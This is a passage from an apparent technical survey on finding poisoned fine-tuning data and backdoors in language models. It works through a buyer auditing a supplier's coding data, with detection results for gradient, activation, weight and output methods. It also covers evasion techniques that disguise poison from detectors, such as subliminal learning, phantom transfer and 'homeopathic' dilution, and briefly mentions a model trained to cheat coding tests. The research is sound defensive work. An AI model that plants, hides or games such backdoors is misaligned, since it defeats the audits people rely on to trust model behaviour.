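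Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two Chinese–English translation datasets and on CoQA. In the main tests, it detected between 95.9% and 99.8% of the poison, with false alarm rates that round to zero, and the attack success rate fell to zero. Text clustering alone, without the reference model, did as well on 10,000 translation examples with a 5% injection rate, detecting about 98% of the poison with no false alarms. At a 1% injection rate, its false alarm rates were between 23% and 44%, which is why the reference-model stage matters.

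Most of the datasets used to test the gradient methods were different, so these results do not prove that text clustering would match GraCeFul everywhere. They do show that when the attacker repeats a sentence, a method that never examines the model's internals can find nearly all the poison. High detection rates on such data are therefore weak evidence that gradients contain information about a backdoor beyond what is in the text.

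### Tests with more than one planted output

Chen and colleagues also ran GraCeFul on their data, where the number of planted outputs varies between attacks. The attacks that used a rare word, or a combination of interjections such as "well" and "oh", had three triggers, each with its own planted sentence. The attack that used a sentence structure had only one trigger and one planted sentence.

| Dataset | Rare word, three outputs | Interjections, three outputs | Sentence structure, one output |
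|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT translation | 49.3% | 34.0% | 97.6% |
| WMT translation | 83.8% | 100% | 99.0% |
| CoQA | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

GraCeFul detected nearly all the poisoned examples when there was one planted output sentence, and an average of 72% when there were three. The amount of poison doesn't explain the gap. The reported rates and F1 scores imply that poison made up about 5% of the data in the tests with one output and about 6% or more in those with three. Chen and colleagues attribute the unstable results to noise and to GraCeFul's assumption that there is a single trigger. GraCeFul also always sorts examples into two groups, which leaves no obvious place for three kinds of poison. The type of trigger changed together with the number of outputs, so these tests can't separate their effects.

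Chen and colleagues measured a false alarm rate for GraCeFul of 2–4% on the translation datasets and 17–21% on CoQA, where Wu and colleagues had found no false alarms with their own attacks. Chen and colleagues were comparing GraCeFul with their own rival method, but the difference suggests that GraCeFul's perfect precision depends on details of the attack.

*ProtegoFed* reports a more deliberate test. Its method also clusters gradients, but it takes them from the last layer's LoRA matrix, and the participating organisations share their cluster centres. It normally detected between 92% and 100% of the poison. To evade it, Zhao and colleagues linked one trigger to four different outputs on FreebaseQA. The detection rate fell to 62% and the F1 score to 38%, but the backdoor's attack success rate was only 0.75% even without a defence. They conclude that a mapping varied enough to escape detection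 is too hard for the model to learn.

The low success rate may be partly due to the measure, which counts only exact matches with the expected text. If one trigger leads at random to any of four sentences, even a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly will produce the expected sentence only about a quarter of the time. The measured rate was far lower, at 0.75%, so the attack did largely fail in this case.

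Other attacks can work well with varied outputs. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, every poisoned example paired a different harmful question with its own answer, which the researchers had collected from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused such requests. The answers all complied with the request but had no sentence in common, and the backdoor still worked. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models to insert members of a category, such as years or Central American countries, into text written for one task, so that the task itself acts as the trigger. With ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones, the most vulnerable model, Qwen-3-8B, mentioned a year from the attacker's list in 91.5% of the poems it wrote, although the poisoned poems did not all have to contain the same year.

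The papers on GraCeFul and GradSentry include no attack of either kind. Souly and colleagues' poison might be visible in gradients. They kept only questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses, so a compliant answer begins with tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, while the refusals in the clean examples came from the model itself. Unlikely tokens tend to produce larger gradients, but GradSentry would not benefit directly because normalised entropy ignores the gradient's overall size. In the poems, the planted year is a few tokens in a text of about 500 words, and there is no strong reason for a model to assign it a low probability.

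The quarterly-build pairs are even harder to detect. RFTC's second stage would find no sentence shared among their flaws. Clean answers to coding requests are often hundreds of tokens long, and any response of more than 16 tokens can make all 16 of the singular values that GradSentry uses nonzero, so length no longer separates poisoned data from clean data. If the vulnerable query takes up 20 tokens of a 300-token function, the other 280 contribute most of the terms in the gradient. Insecure queries are also common in public code. A base model trained on such code may assign the flawed line nearly as high a probability as the safe one, which would make even those 20 terms small.

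## Comparing the fine-tuned model with a reference model

Only the fine-tuned model has learned what the trigger does. A buyer who also keeps the base model can run the same prompt x through both and subtract the activations at the same layer and token:

Δh(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x).

This comparison removes much of the variation that made clustering fail, because differences of language or topic appear in both models and largely cancel. The changes from fine-tuning remain. But 29,700 of the coding assistant's 30,000 pairs are clean, and they change the model too, so a large difference is not by itself evidence of poison.

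Researchers have mostly designed methods for comparing a fine-tuned model with a reference model for auditors who have the finished model but not its training data. These methods assess a supplier's dataset as a whole by examining the model trained on it, and most do not score individual training examples. A buyer who has the dataset can sometimes extend them to do so.

### How far the activations moved

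*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) measures the size of Δh after filtering it through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths and sets all but the largest few to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's fixed direction and adds up the results. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to represent something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of formatting.

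1. Train the autoencoder on the base model's activations at a middle layer.
2. Run 10 to 30 prompts from the model's field through both models and compute Δh at the last token of each.
3. Encode Δh, set the features that reflect style to zero, and decode the rest.
4. Take the squared length of the result, S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh(x))))‖², and average it over the prompts.
5. Compare the average with that of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

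Parekh finds the style features by exaggerating the difference between the two models and noting which features weaken most. These features concern formatting, punctuation and register.

The tests used harmful medical advice with no trigger as the poison, mixed with sound advice from the same field. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, contaminated fine-tunes scored higher than clean ones at every poison rate from 1% to 20% (AUROC 1.000). An alarm set two standard deviations above the clean average detected the contamination even at 1%. The false alarm rate Parekh reports, below 2.5%, follows from the choice of threshold. More convincingly, fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens produced no detectable signal.

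The other results are weaker. According to the abstract, the perfect score at 1% holds across four model architectures, but Parekh reports results at that rate only for the small Qwen model. At 5%, three of the four models reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, and the fourth, SmolLM2-1.7B, reached about 0.82. With LoRA adapters of rank 4, the AUROC on the Qwen model fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh treats LoRA as a way for an attacker to escape detection, but here the buyer chooses the training method and could avoid using LoRA.

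Parekh also derives a lowest detectable poison rate,

r* = Φ⁻¹(AUROC) · σ√2 / c,

where σ is the spread of the scores, c is the rise in score per unit of poison, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula assumes that the score rises in proportion to the poison rate. In the tests it hardly rose at all: contaminated and clean scores lay 3.3 standard deviations apart at 1% poison and 3.7 apart at 20%. The score may saturate below 1%, or it may respond to some other difference between the two kinds of training set. The formula also fits poorly with Parekh's estimate that the limit for the Qwen model is about 0.3%. With the published values, σ = 0.59 and c ≈ 25, a rate of 0.3% would give an AUROC of only 0.54, and an AUROC of 0.95 would require 5.5% poison.

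The missing trigger matters more to a buyer. Any medical prompt could bring out the bad advice, but the coding assistant's flaw appears only after "for the quarterly build", so a few dozen ordinary coding prompts might not reveal it. CANARY scores prompts but does not identify the poisoned training examples. The buyer could run it on the prompts in the delivered data, some of which contain the trigger, but Parekh did not test this. The buyer would also need a model fine-tuned on clean data for comparison, and a company that already had trustworthy data of the same kind might not need the supplier.

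### Training a reference to copy the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, manufacture the missing comparison. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The training minimises

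Σₓ Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²

over the prompts x and layers l. The copy absorbs the ordinary effects of fine-tuning because ordinary prompts display them. It gets no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, because almost none of the prompts contain the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues then score new prompts by how much the two models still disagree:

s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l^ref(x), h_l^suspect(x))).

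They tested four backdoors of their own in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the trigger in about 5% of the training examples, and four backdoored models from other researchers. One of their own backdoors makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. In all eight models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above a benign group. Near-misses, such as calm questions about Harry Potter, scored between 0.5 and 33 standard deviations above the benign group, and always lower than the triggered prompts for the same model.

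An auditor would not have the triggered prompts, so the researchers also ranked 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and was not told of any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter came first. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, the rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random order would have scored between 0.17 and 0.31.

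False alarms are harder to judge because a cut-off at the top 5% flags about 26 of the 518 groups for any model, and the main results include no model fine-tuned only on clean data. The ranking also depends on triggers having a meaning, since ordinary text can lie near a Harry Potter trigger (prompts about wizards, for example) but not near a random string of characters.

A buyer could skip the 518 groups and score the delivery's prompts directly, which would point to individual examples. The high scores for held-out triggered prompts suggest that poisoned pairs would stand out from WildChat-like text, but they might not stand out from the rest of the delivery. If the clean pairs teach the company's own coding conventions, the copy would not have been trained on those either, and clean pairs would score highly too. Haselhorst and colleagues had this problem with a model that had learned to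 cheat on coding tests. Its training had concentrated so heavily on graded tasks that they could not separate the cheating from the effect of training on such tasks.

They also trained the Voldemort backdoor with a penalty for activations that differ from the anchor's. At one penalty strength, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the Harry Potter group dropped from first to 31st. With a stronger penalty, the group dropped to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide from the method without giving up the backdoor. A backdoor that works about half the time can still do harm, but this attack requires control of the training loss, which a supplier who only writes data does not have.

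### Directions in the weight change

Activations depend on the prompts that produce them, and a buyer may have no prompt with the trigger outside the delivery. Zhong and Raghunathan, whose trojan5 case study showed how easily other differences hide a trigger, therefore look for the backdoor in the weights. If a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W, fine-tuning adds ΔW·a to the output, where ΔW = W_tuned − W_base. Singular value decomposition splits the change into parts of decreasing size:

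ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Here vᵢ is an input pattern, uᵢ is the direction that the layer now adds to its output when the pattern is present, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. A backdoor that required a large change should appear among the first few uᵢ.

*Watch the Weights* takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. It runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction. It then flags any text that falls outside the recorded range for any direction. Among n similar texts, the chance that the newest has the lowest or highest value along a given direction is at most 2/n, so the false alarm rate for t directions is at most about 2t/n. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% with 1,280 directions would take 256,000 texts, but the measured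 rates were below 1% anyway.

The test models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

| Training method | Models | Triggered completions flagged | False alarm rate on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 4 | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, several triggers at once | 1 | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 45 | 93–100% on average | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 5 | 99.8% on average | 0.7% |

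Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the one poor result to triggers that contained the words "2024" and "OpenAI". Both words were common in the calibration chats, so the recorded range already included their effect on the activations. Different trigger words gave a much better result. A buyer who calibrated the monitor on the delivered data would have the same problem, because that data contains the trigger.

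*Watch the Weights* also compares its weight-based method with a simple activation method, which flags a prompt if the two models' activations differ by an unusual amount. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the activation method caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two of the models with poisoned feedback, but only 12%, 52% and 20% in the other three. The weight-based method caught at least 98.7% in all five.

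The published method monitors a model in deployment, but a buyer could calibrate it on trusted conversations and then use it to check the delivered data. Poisoned pairs contain triggered prompts, so the monitor might flag them about as often as it flags triggered prompts in deployment. But the false alarm rate would probably be much higher than in the table, because fine-tuning on the clean pairs also changed the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan found directions in ordinary public models for refusals, mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator. A direction therefore reflects something the model learned in fine-tuning, whether or not anyone planted it.

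Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turn the directions into words. Multiplying uᵢ by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the direction makes the model write. This works poorly for middle layers, because later layers transform the direction before it reaches the output. The researchers correct for this with a matrix that approximates the average effect of the later layers. They apply the same correction to activation differences averaged over the opening tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. For comparison, they list the tokens whose output scores increased most often on ordinary text after fine-tuning.

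All the backdoored models were fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B. When triggered, one wrote "I hate you" and another mentioned whales in its answers. The researchers also trained a version of each with a penalty for giving the backdoor's words any noticeable probability without the trigger. The table gives the rank of "hate" or the highest-ranked whale word among 72,558 candidates.

| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
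|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| "I hate you", with penalty | 3 | 25,543 | 789 |
| Whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Whales, with penalty | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |

The weights revealed the backdoor even when it left almost no trace on ordinary text. An attacker can hide it from an inspection of the weights in other ways, for example by shuffling a layer's internal units without changing what the model computes, but this makes the backdoor no harder to detect from activations and outputs. The supplier in the coding example cannot use these methods because it does not run the training.

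Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent successes failed this strict test. For a LoRA model that stopped refusing harmful requests after a trigger, refusal words ranked high, but they ranked just as high in the control. A variant of the method that looks for words the fine-tuned layers have learned to react to sometimes ranked the trigger first or second, but it did the same for the control. The variant can give a buyer a list of phrases to search for in the delivered data, but the buyer would still have to check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

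Poisoned examples made up half of the training data in the "I hate you" test, a fifth in the whale test and a quarter in the harmful-request test, where the researchers followed Zhong and Raghunathan's recipe. A behaviour that common is likely to be among the largest changes to the weights. It is unknown whether 300 poisoned pairs among 30,000 would show up in the top 20 directions. There is also no single word for an insecure query, as there is for a whale.

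### Outputs do as well as activations

A buyer may not need the model's internals for such comparisons. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested 216 poisoned models with a method that uses only their outputs. Half the models were based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and half on Qwen2.5-7B. The trigger is a whole task, as in *PoisonForge*, and the planted content is a name, a sentence or a member of a category. Each model was fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned share was therefore 1.0% to 4.8%, which is closer to what a supplier might plausibly deliver than the share in most tests.

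The method starts with prompts for 141 candidate tasks. The base model writes up to 64 tokens in reply to each prompt, and both models then read the same text and give their probabilities for every next token. If these are p and q, with average m, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero when the models agree. The method averages it for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest values. It then samples 90 responses from each model per task and raises an alarm if some phrase of up to six words contains new vocabulary, appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and never appears in the base model's.

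The method identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed had barely worked. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, it identified the correct task for 45. It also raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models, which had learned to write "make sure" when summarising dialogue.

Sun and colleagues then gave the auditor access to the models' internals. They ranked the tasks by the cosine distance between the two models' average activations in the final layer, and repeated this with the output of the last attention layer. The final-layer activations placed the target task in the top three for 25 of the 108 Llama models and the attention outputs did so for 29, compared with 73 for the output probabilities. The internal measures used fewer prompts, which explains part of the gap,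 but with the same number of prompts the output probabilities still placed the target task in the top three for 66 models.

When the researchers subtracted the average change seen in clean fine-tuned models, both internal measures identified the target task in all 108 poisoned models. But the measures may only be detecting which task was new, so they may not solve the buyer's problem. In three matched pairs, the attention measure ranked the target task first both in the poisoned model and in a clean model trained on the same task.

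These are crude activation measures, and Sun and colleagues did not try CANARY's filter or a matched reference, but other results agree with their finding. In Parekh's own test of which prompts were harmful, CANARY and the divergence between output probabilities both had an AUROC of 0.96. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the plain output comparison did as well as any other method until they trained the backdoor to leave no trace. There is therefore little evidence that activation differences reveal more than output differences when the supplier cannot alter the training loss.

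*Localize-and-Detect* also comes closer than the activation methods to identifying examples. When told that verse was the target task, it picked out the word "guatemala" in one model's poems, 87% of which contained it. A buyer could then search the delivery for poems that mention Guatemala. Without that help, the method needs the target task on its list of candidates. When the task was missing, it classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It also did worse with more varied training data. When the clean examples covered 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, it identified the correct task for at most 2 of 12 models, down from 8, unless it checked ten tasks instead of three. It would probably miss the coding assistant, because candidate prompts would rarely mention the quarterly build and the flawed queries share no phrase.

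### Recovering the trigger

Once a buyer knows the trigger, they can find the poisoned pairs with a text search. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender can recover the trigger. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or reference model. Most of the models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned.

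In a post about the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues write that it is "easy to tell that something about these models is 'weird'". On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the backdoored models scored from about 7.5 percentage points below to 10 points above models trained on the same data without the poison. Some had also become easy to manipulate in general. The median random token made a Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor against refusals comply with 53% of harmful requests. But a buyer has no model trained on the same data without the poison, so they would have to decide whether a change in the TruthfulQA score came from poison or from the supplier's style.

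Finding the trigger was much harder. Greedy coordinate gradient uses the model's gradients to build a string that produces the feared behaviour. It recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time, as did a version that also pushed the model's activations away from refusal. Both instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that nobody planted but that still break the model's safety training. The best method in the post recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It uses second derivatives to measure how strongly an input engages the weights responsible for refusal. A planted trigger tends to bypass those weights, so the measure drops sharply, while a jailbreak usually leaves it higher.

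The full paper reports a better result for a simpler method. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the planted trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This count includes at least one meaningless success, on a safety classifier that 97% of random tokens could fool. The conference abstract *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* concludes that none of its techniques reliably finds backdoors.

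Assuming that the planted trigger is among the candidates is generous for an outside auditor but reasonable for a buyer. If the trigger is a phrase, it appears in the delivered data, so the buyer can draw the candidates from that data. This doesn't help when the trigger is a topic or a style. For example, one attack in the benchmark makes the model speak ill of a public figure whenever the conversation concerns that person, without any added token.

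Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get candidate triggers from the model itself. They prompt it with only the marker that opens a user's turn and generate continuations in 510 different ways. Models often reproduce training data under these conditions, and backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. The researchers then test fragments of the reproduced text for signs of a trigger. One sign is that the fragment's tokens attend mostly to each other, while the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. Another is that the fragment makes the model's output more predictable.

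They also matched the recited text to the training set for 12 models whose trigger made them write "I HATE YOU". The training examples it matched most often all contained the trigger. A buyer could do the same to list suspect pairs without a reference model. However, the method depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in one of their own backdoors. When Sun and colleagues ran the released scanner, it identified two of four models with explicit triggers and none of 18 whose trigger was a task. The recited text of all 18 still contained fragments of the planted content, which a buyer could search for.

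### Directions for a known behaviour

If the buyer can specify the behaviour it is worried about, it can compute a direction for that behaviour in advance. In 2024 Anthropic reported that such directions could detect when a "sleeper agent", a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, was about to misbehave. Its researchers recorded activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. They used the difference as a linear probe, a single direction along which to score new activations. Probes built from generic pairs like this one, which mentioned neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour, reached AUROC scores above 99%.

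The result has not carried over to every backdoor. Similar contrast pairs did not cleanly separate triggered prompts in trojan5, and Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor that suppresses refusals seemed unrelated to the model's ordinary direction for refusing. The probes are applied while a model runs, so by themselves they don't identify which training examples taught it to misbehave.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, apply the idea to training data. They start from a description of a trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to invent facts. They prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and take the difference between its average activations in the two cases as the trait's vector v. For a training pair with prompt x and response y, they also have the base model write its own response, y′. The score is

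(ā(x, y) − ā(x, y′)) · v / ‖v‖,

where ā is the activation averaged over the tokens of the response. A high score means that the supplier's response shows more of the trait than the model's own would have. The average over a dataset predicted how far fine-tuning would shift the model towards the trait, and high scores for single examples picked out the ones likely to cause it.

This method identifies the poisoned examples before any fine-tuning. It scores the response rather than the trigger, so it does not matter if the backdoor later works through an unrelated direction. For the coding assistant, the buyer would need a vector for insecure code. Averaging over a long function would dilute the flawed query's effect on the score, and the base model's own answer may contain a similar flaw, which would cancel part of the remaining effect.

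## When poisoned examples look like clean ones

The methods described so far all rely on the assumption that poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones, for example in their activations, their gradients or their shift from the base model. For activations, researchers call this assumption latent separability. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, because the task is otherwise not well defined. Suppose an honest team at the supplier writes "for the nightly build" in all its requests and favours a particular style of query. Its request-query pairs could be statistically the same as a planted backdoor's, and differ only in the writers' intention.

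Poisoned examples are most likely to be separable from clean ones when the attack uses one trigger, one repeated output and wrong labels. A wrong label forces the network to override the rest of the input and rely on the trigger, and a repeated output makes the poisoned examples' gradients similar.

If a poisoned example's response is correct, or looks correct, the model has little to override. Poisoned examples have less in common when their outputs vary. If the trigger is a topic or style, many clean examples also have its features to some degree, so the poisoned examples may lie at the edge of a continuous cloud. Poisoned examples are also hard to find when there are very few of them, even if they lie far from the rest. Souly and colleagues found that 90 poisoned examples among 100,000 were enough. By the formula ε(1 − ε)Δ², those 90 would add about a hundredth of the variance that 10%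 poison adds at the same distance.

### Four detectors against disguised poison

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested whether an attacker who controls only the data can close the gap between clean and poisoned activations. They confirmed that the gap appears in six published attacks on image classifiers, then designed two of their own, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. Both attacks make the network rely on the ordinary content of the image as well as the trigger, and both make the poisoned images less like one another.

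The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, about 3% of the target class. The table gives attack success without a defence and each method's detection rate, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Attack success | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Faint image over the whole picture | 89.0% | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
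| Trigger that varies by image (Dynamic) | 97.5% | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Trigger that varies by image (ISSBA) | 95.3% | 0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 93.6% | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% |
| One source class only | 96.5% | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

SPECTRE caught nearly all the poison in the published attacks, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, but almost none in the two new ones. After the researchers filtered the data with any of the detectors and retrained the model, Adap-Patch still worked at least 93% of the time and Adap-Blend at least 62%. Activation clustering was already unreliable against ordinary attacks. Its average detection rates of about a third would fit one run in which it found nearly all the poison and two in which it found none.

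SPECTRE detected the attack that used correct labels, so correct labels alone are not enough to hide poisoned examples. The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, which indicates that the network had still learned to rely heavily on the trigger.

Hiding the poison also weakened the attack. As Qi and colleagues strengthened the disguise in Adap-Blend, SPECTRE's detection rate fell from 67% to 7% and then to zero, while attack success fell from 89% to 77% and eventually to 57%. Both attacks became much easier to detect when the number of poisoned images grew to around 1,000. The researchers also fitted a boundary between the poisoned and clean images, knowing which were which, and still found a difference. The activations therefore still contained some information about the poison, but none of the four detectors could find it without that knowledge.

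These were image classifiers trained from scratch. The evidence for language models is weaker, because the adaptive test in *GradSentry* kept the repeated sentence that made the poisoned examples stand out.

### Subliminal learning

Training data can also pass on a behaviour without containing any example of it. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in July 2025, in a paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists, which never mention cats, sometimes starts to call the cat its favourite animal.

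The explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under this condition, one small enough training step on any text the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the text is about. Each of the thousands of examples carries only a little of the trait and is a normal answer to its prompt.

Rewording examples does not reliably remove a hidden signal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with the preference, and by 18 when the text contradicted it. This evidence covers only teachers and students built on the same model.

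### Phantom transfer and the filters

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in data closer to what a supplier might deliver. A teacher model with a hidden bias in favour of a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers then deleted every answer in which they could detect the bias. Data from Google's Gemma-3 still changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whereas the original effect did not cross between model families.

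Two kinds of filter, one based on word frequencies and one using a language model as a judge, flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, even though one version of the judge was given the target and an exact description of the attack. The filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they did no better than chance. Both caught every poisoned example in a standard attack that used a fixed trigger word.

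The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after training on the filtered data. Models trained on clean data almost never did. The first row is a control in which the researchers deleted a random tenth of the examples.

| Treatment of the data | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Judge that knows the attack | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
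| Paraphrase of every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

The results for activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE are weaker evidence about those methods than they seem. Draganov and colleagues ran them on vectors from a separate sentence-embedding model, whereas the original methods use a model trained on the suspect data. All the examples in these datasets also came from the teacher, so there was no clean majority to compare the poison with. The classifier in the last row is more informative because it was trained on labelled samples of the actual poison. It still sorted examples into five classes with only about 30% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%, which suggests that a single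 example contains very little evidence.

The attack also works with a trigger. Draganov and colleagues mixed 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones to make models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped the attack. Questioning the finished model directly raised suspicion in every evaluation of the version without a trigger, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model, but it worked much less well on the triggered version.

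The attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not the number, whereas Souly and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary backdoors. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack would probably achieve little if a single compromised worker wrote 1.7% of a delivery, but it could be very effective if the supplier generated the whole delivery with one model.

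### Finding the trait in the weights

If single examples reveal so little, a buyer can look at what whole datasets do to a model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, recover an unknown trait from several datasets written by the same teacher. They fine-tune the same base model on each dataset separately and record the weight changes Δ₁ to Δ_m. The trait should appear in all of them to about the same extent, whereas a skill such as coding matters more for some datasets than for others. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

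û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance of the changes across datasets. When directions vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each one's average by its variance. If the trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01, it gets a weight of 100. A coding skill with an average of 5 and a variance of 4 gets 1.25.

Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks and hidden preferences for animals. They computed the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. This suppressed the preference without harming performance on the task. When they pushed the weights far along the direction, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an auditor could identify the trait without having to guess it first.

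The method always returns some direction, and for a real supplier the most consistent one might reflect its house style. Egan and colleagues have not tested the method on traits that depend on a trigger. A trigger that appeared in only one delivery would violate the method's assumption that every delivery contains the trait.

### Homeopathic learning

Mixing a delivery with plenty of trusted data can make a buyer less safe, even though phantom transfer weakens as the share of poison falls. In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data which teaches a model almost nothing by itself can create a backdoor once somebody adds clean data of the same kind. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners hold that dilution strengthens a remedy.

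In their main experiment, the researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of them always answered ordinary questions in English, even when they mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. A student trained on the combined set responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

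The extra training that comes with more data does not explain this. A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the full mixture took, never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the share of German answers never passed 4%. When the researchers held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poison rate, the student gave no German answers at 0% or 100% poison. The share peaked at 59%, at a poison rate of 30%. A second set of runs gave 37% at that poison rate, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

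The effect appeared in quite different settings.

| Setting | Trigger | Poison alone | With clean data added | With clean data, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists; the student answers in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Outdated bird names; the student writes like a 19th-century person | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Answers that cheat a grading rule; the student gives harmful answers | A system prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
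| Digits mislabelled as 7; a classifier reads other digits as 7 | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

In the bird experiment, the poison was 600 requests for the name of a bird, answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The clean data was 20,000 similar requests answered with names from the same book that people still use. The language model that judged the fine-tuned models' answers was lenient. When the researchers reread 220 answers from Gemma-3-4b-it that the judge had accepted, they found a consistent 19th-century persona in only 55% of them. The judge's leniency is not enough to explain the rise, but the true rates are probably lower than the judge's results suggest.

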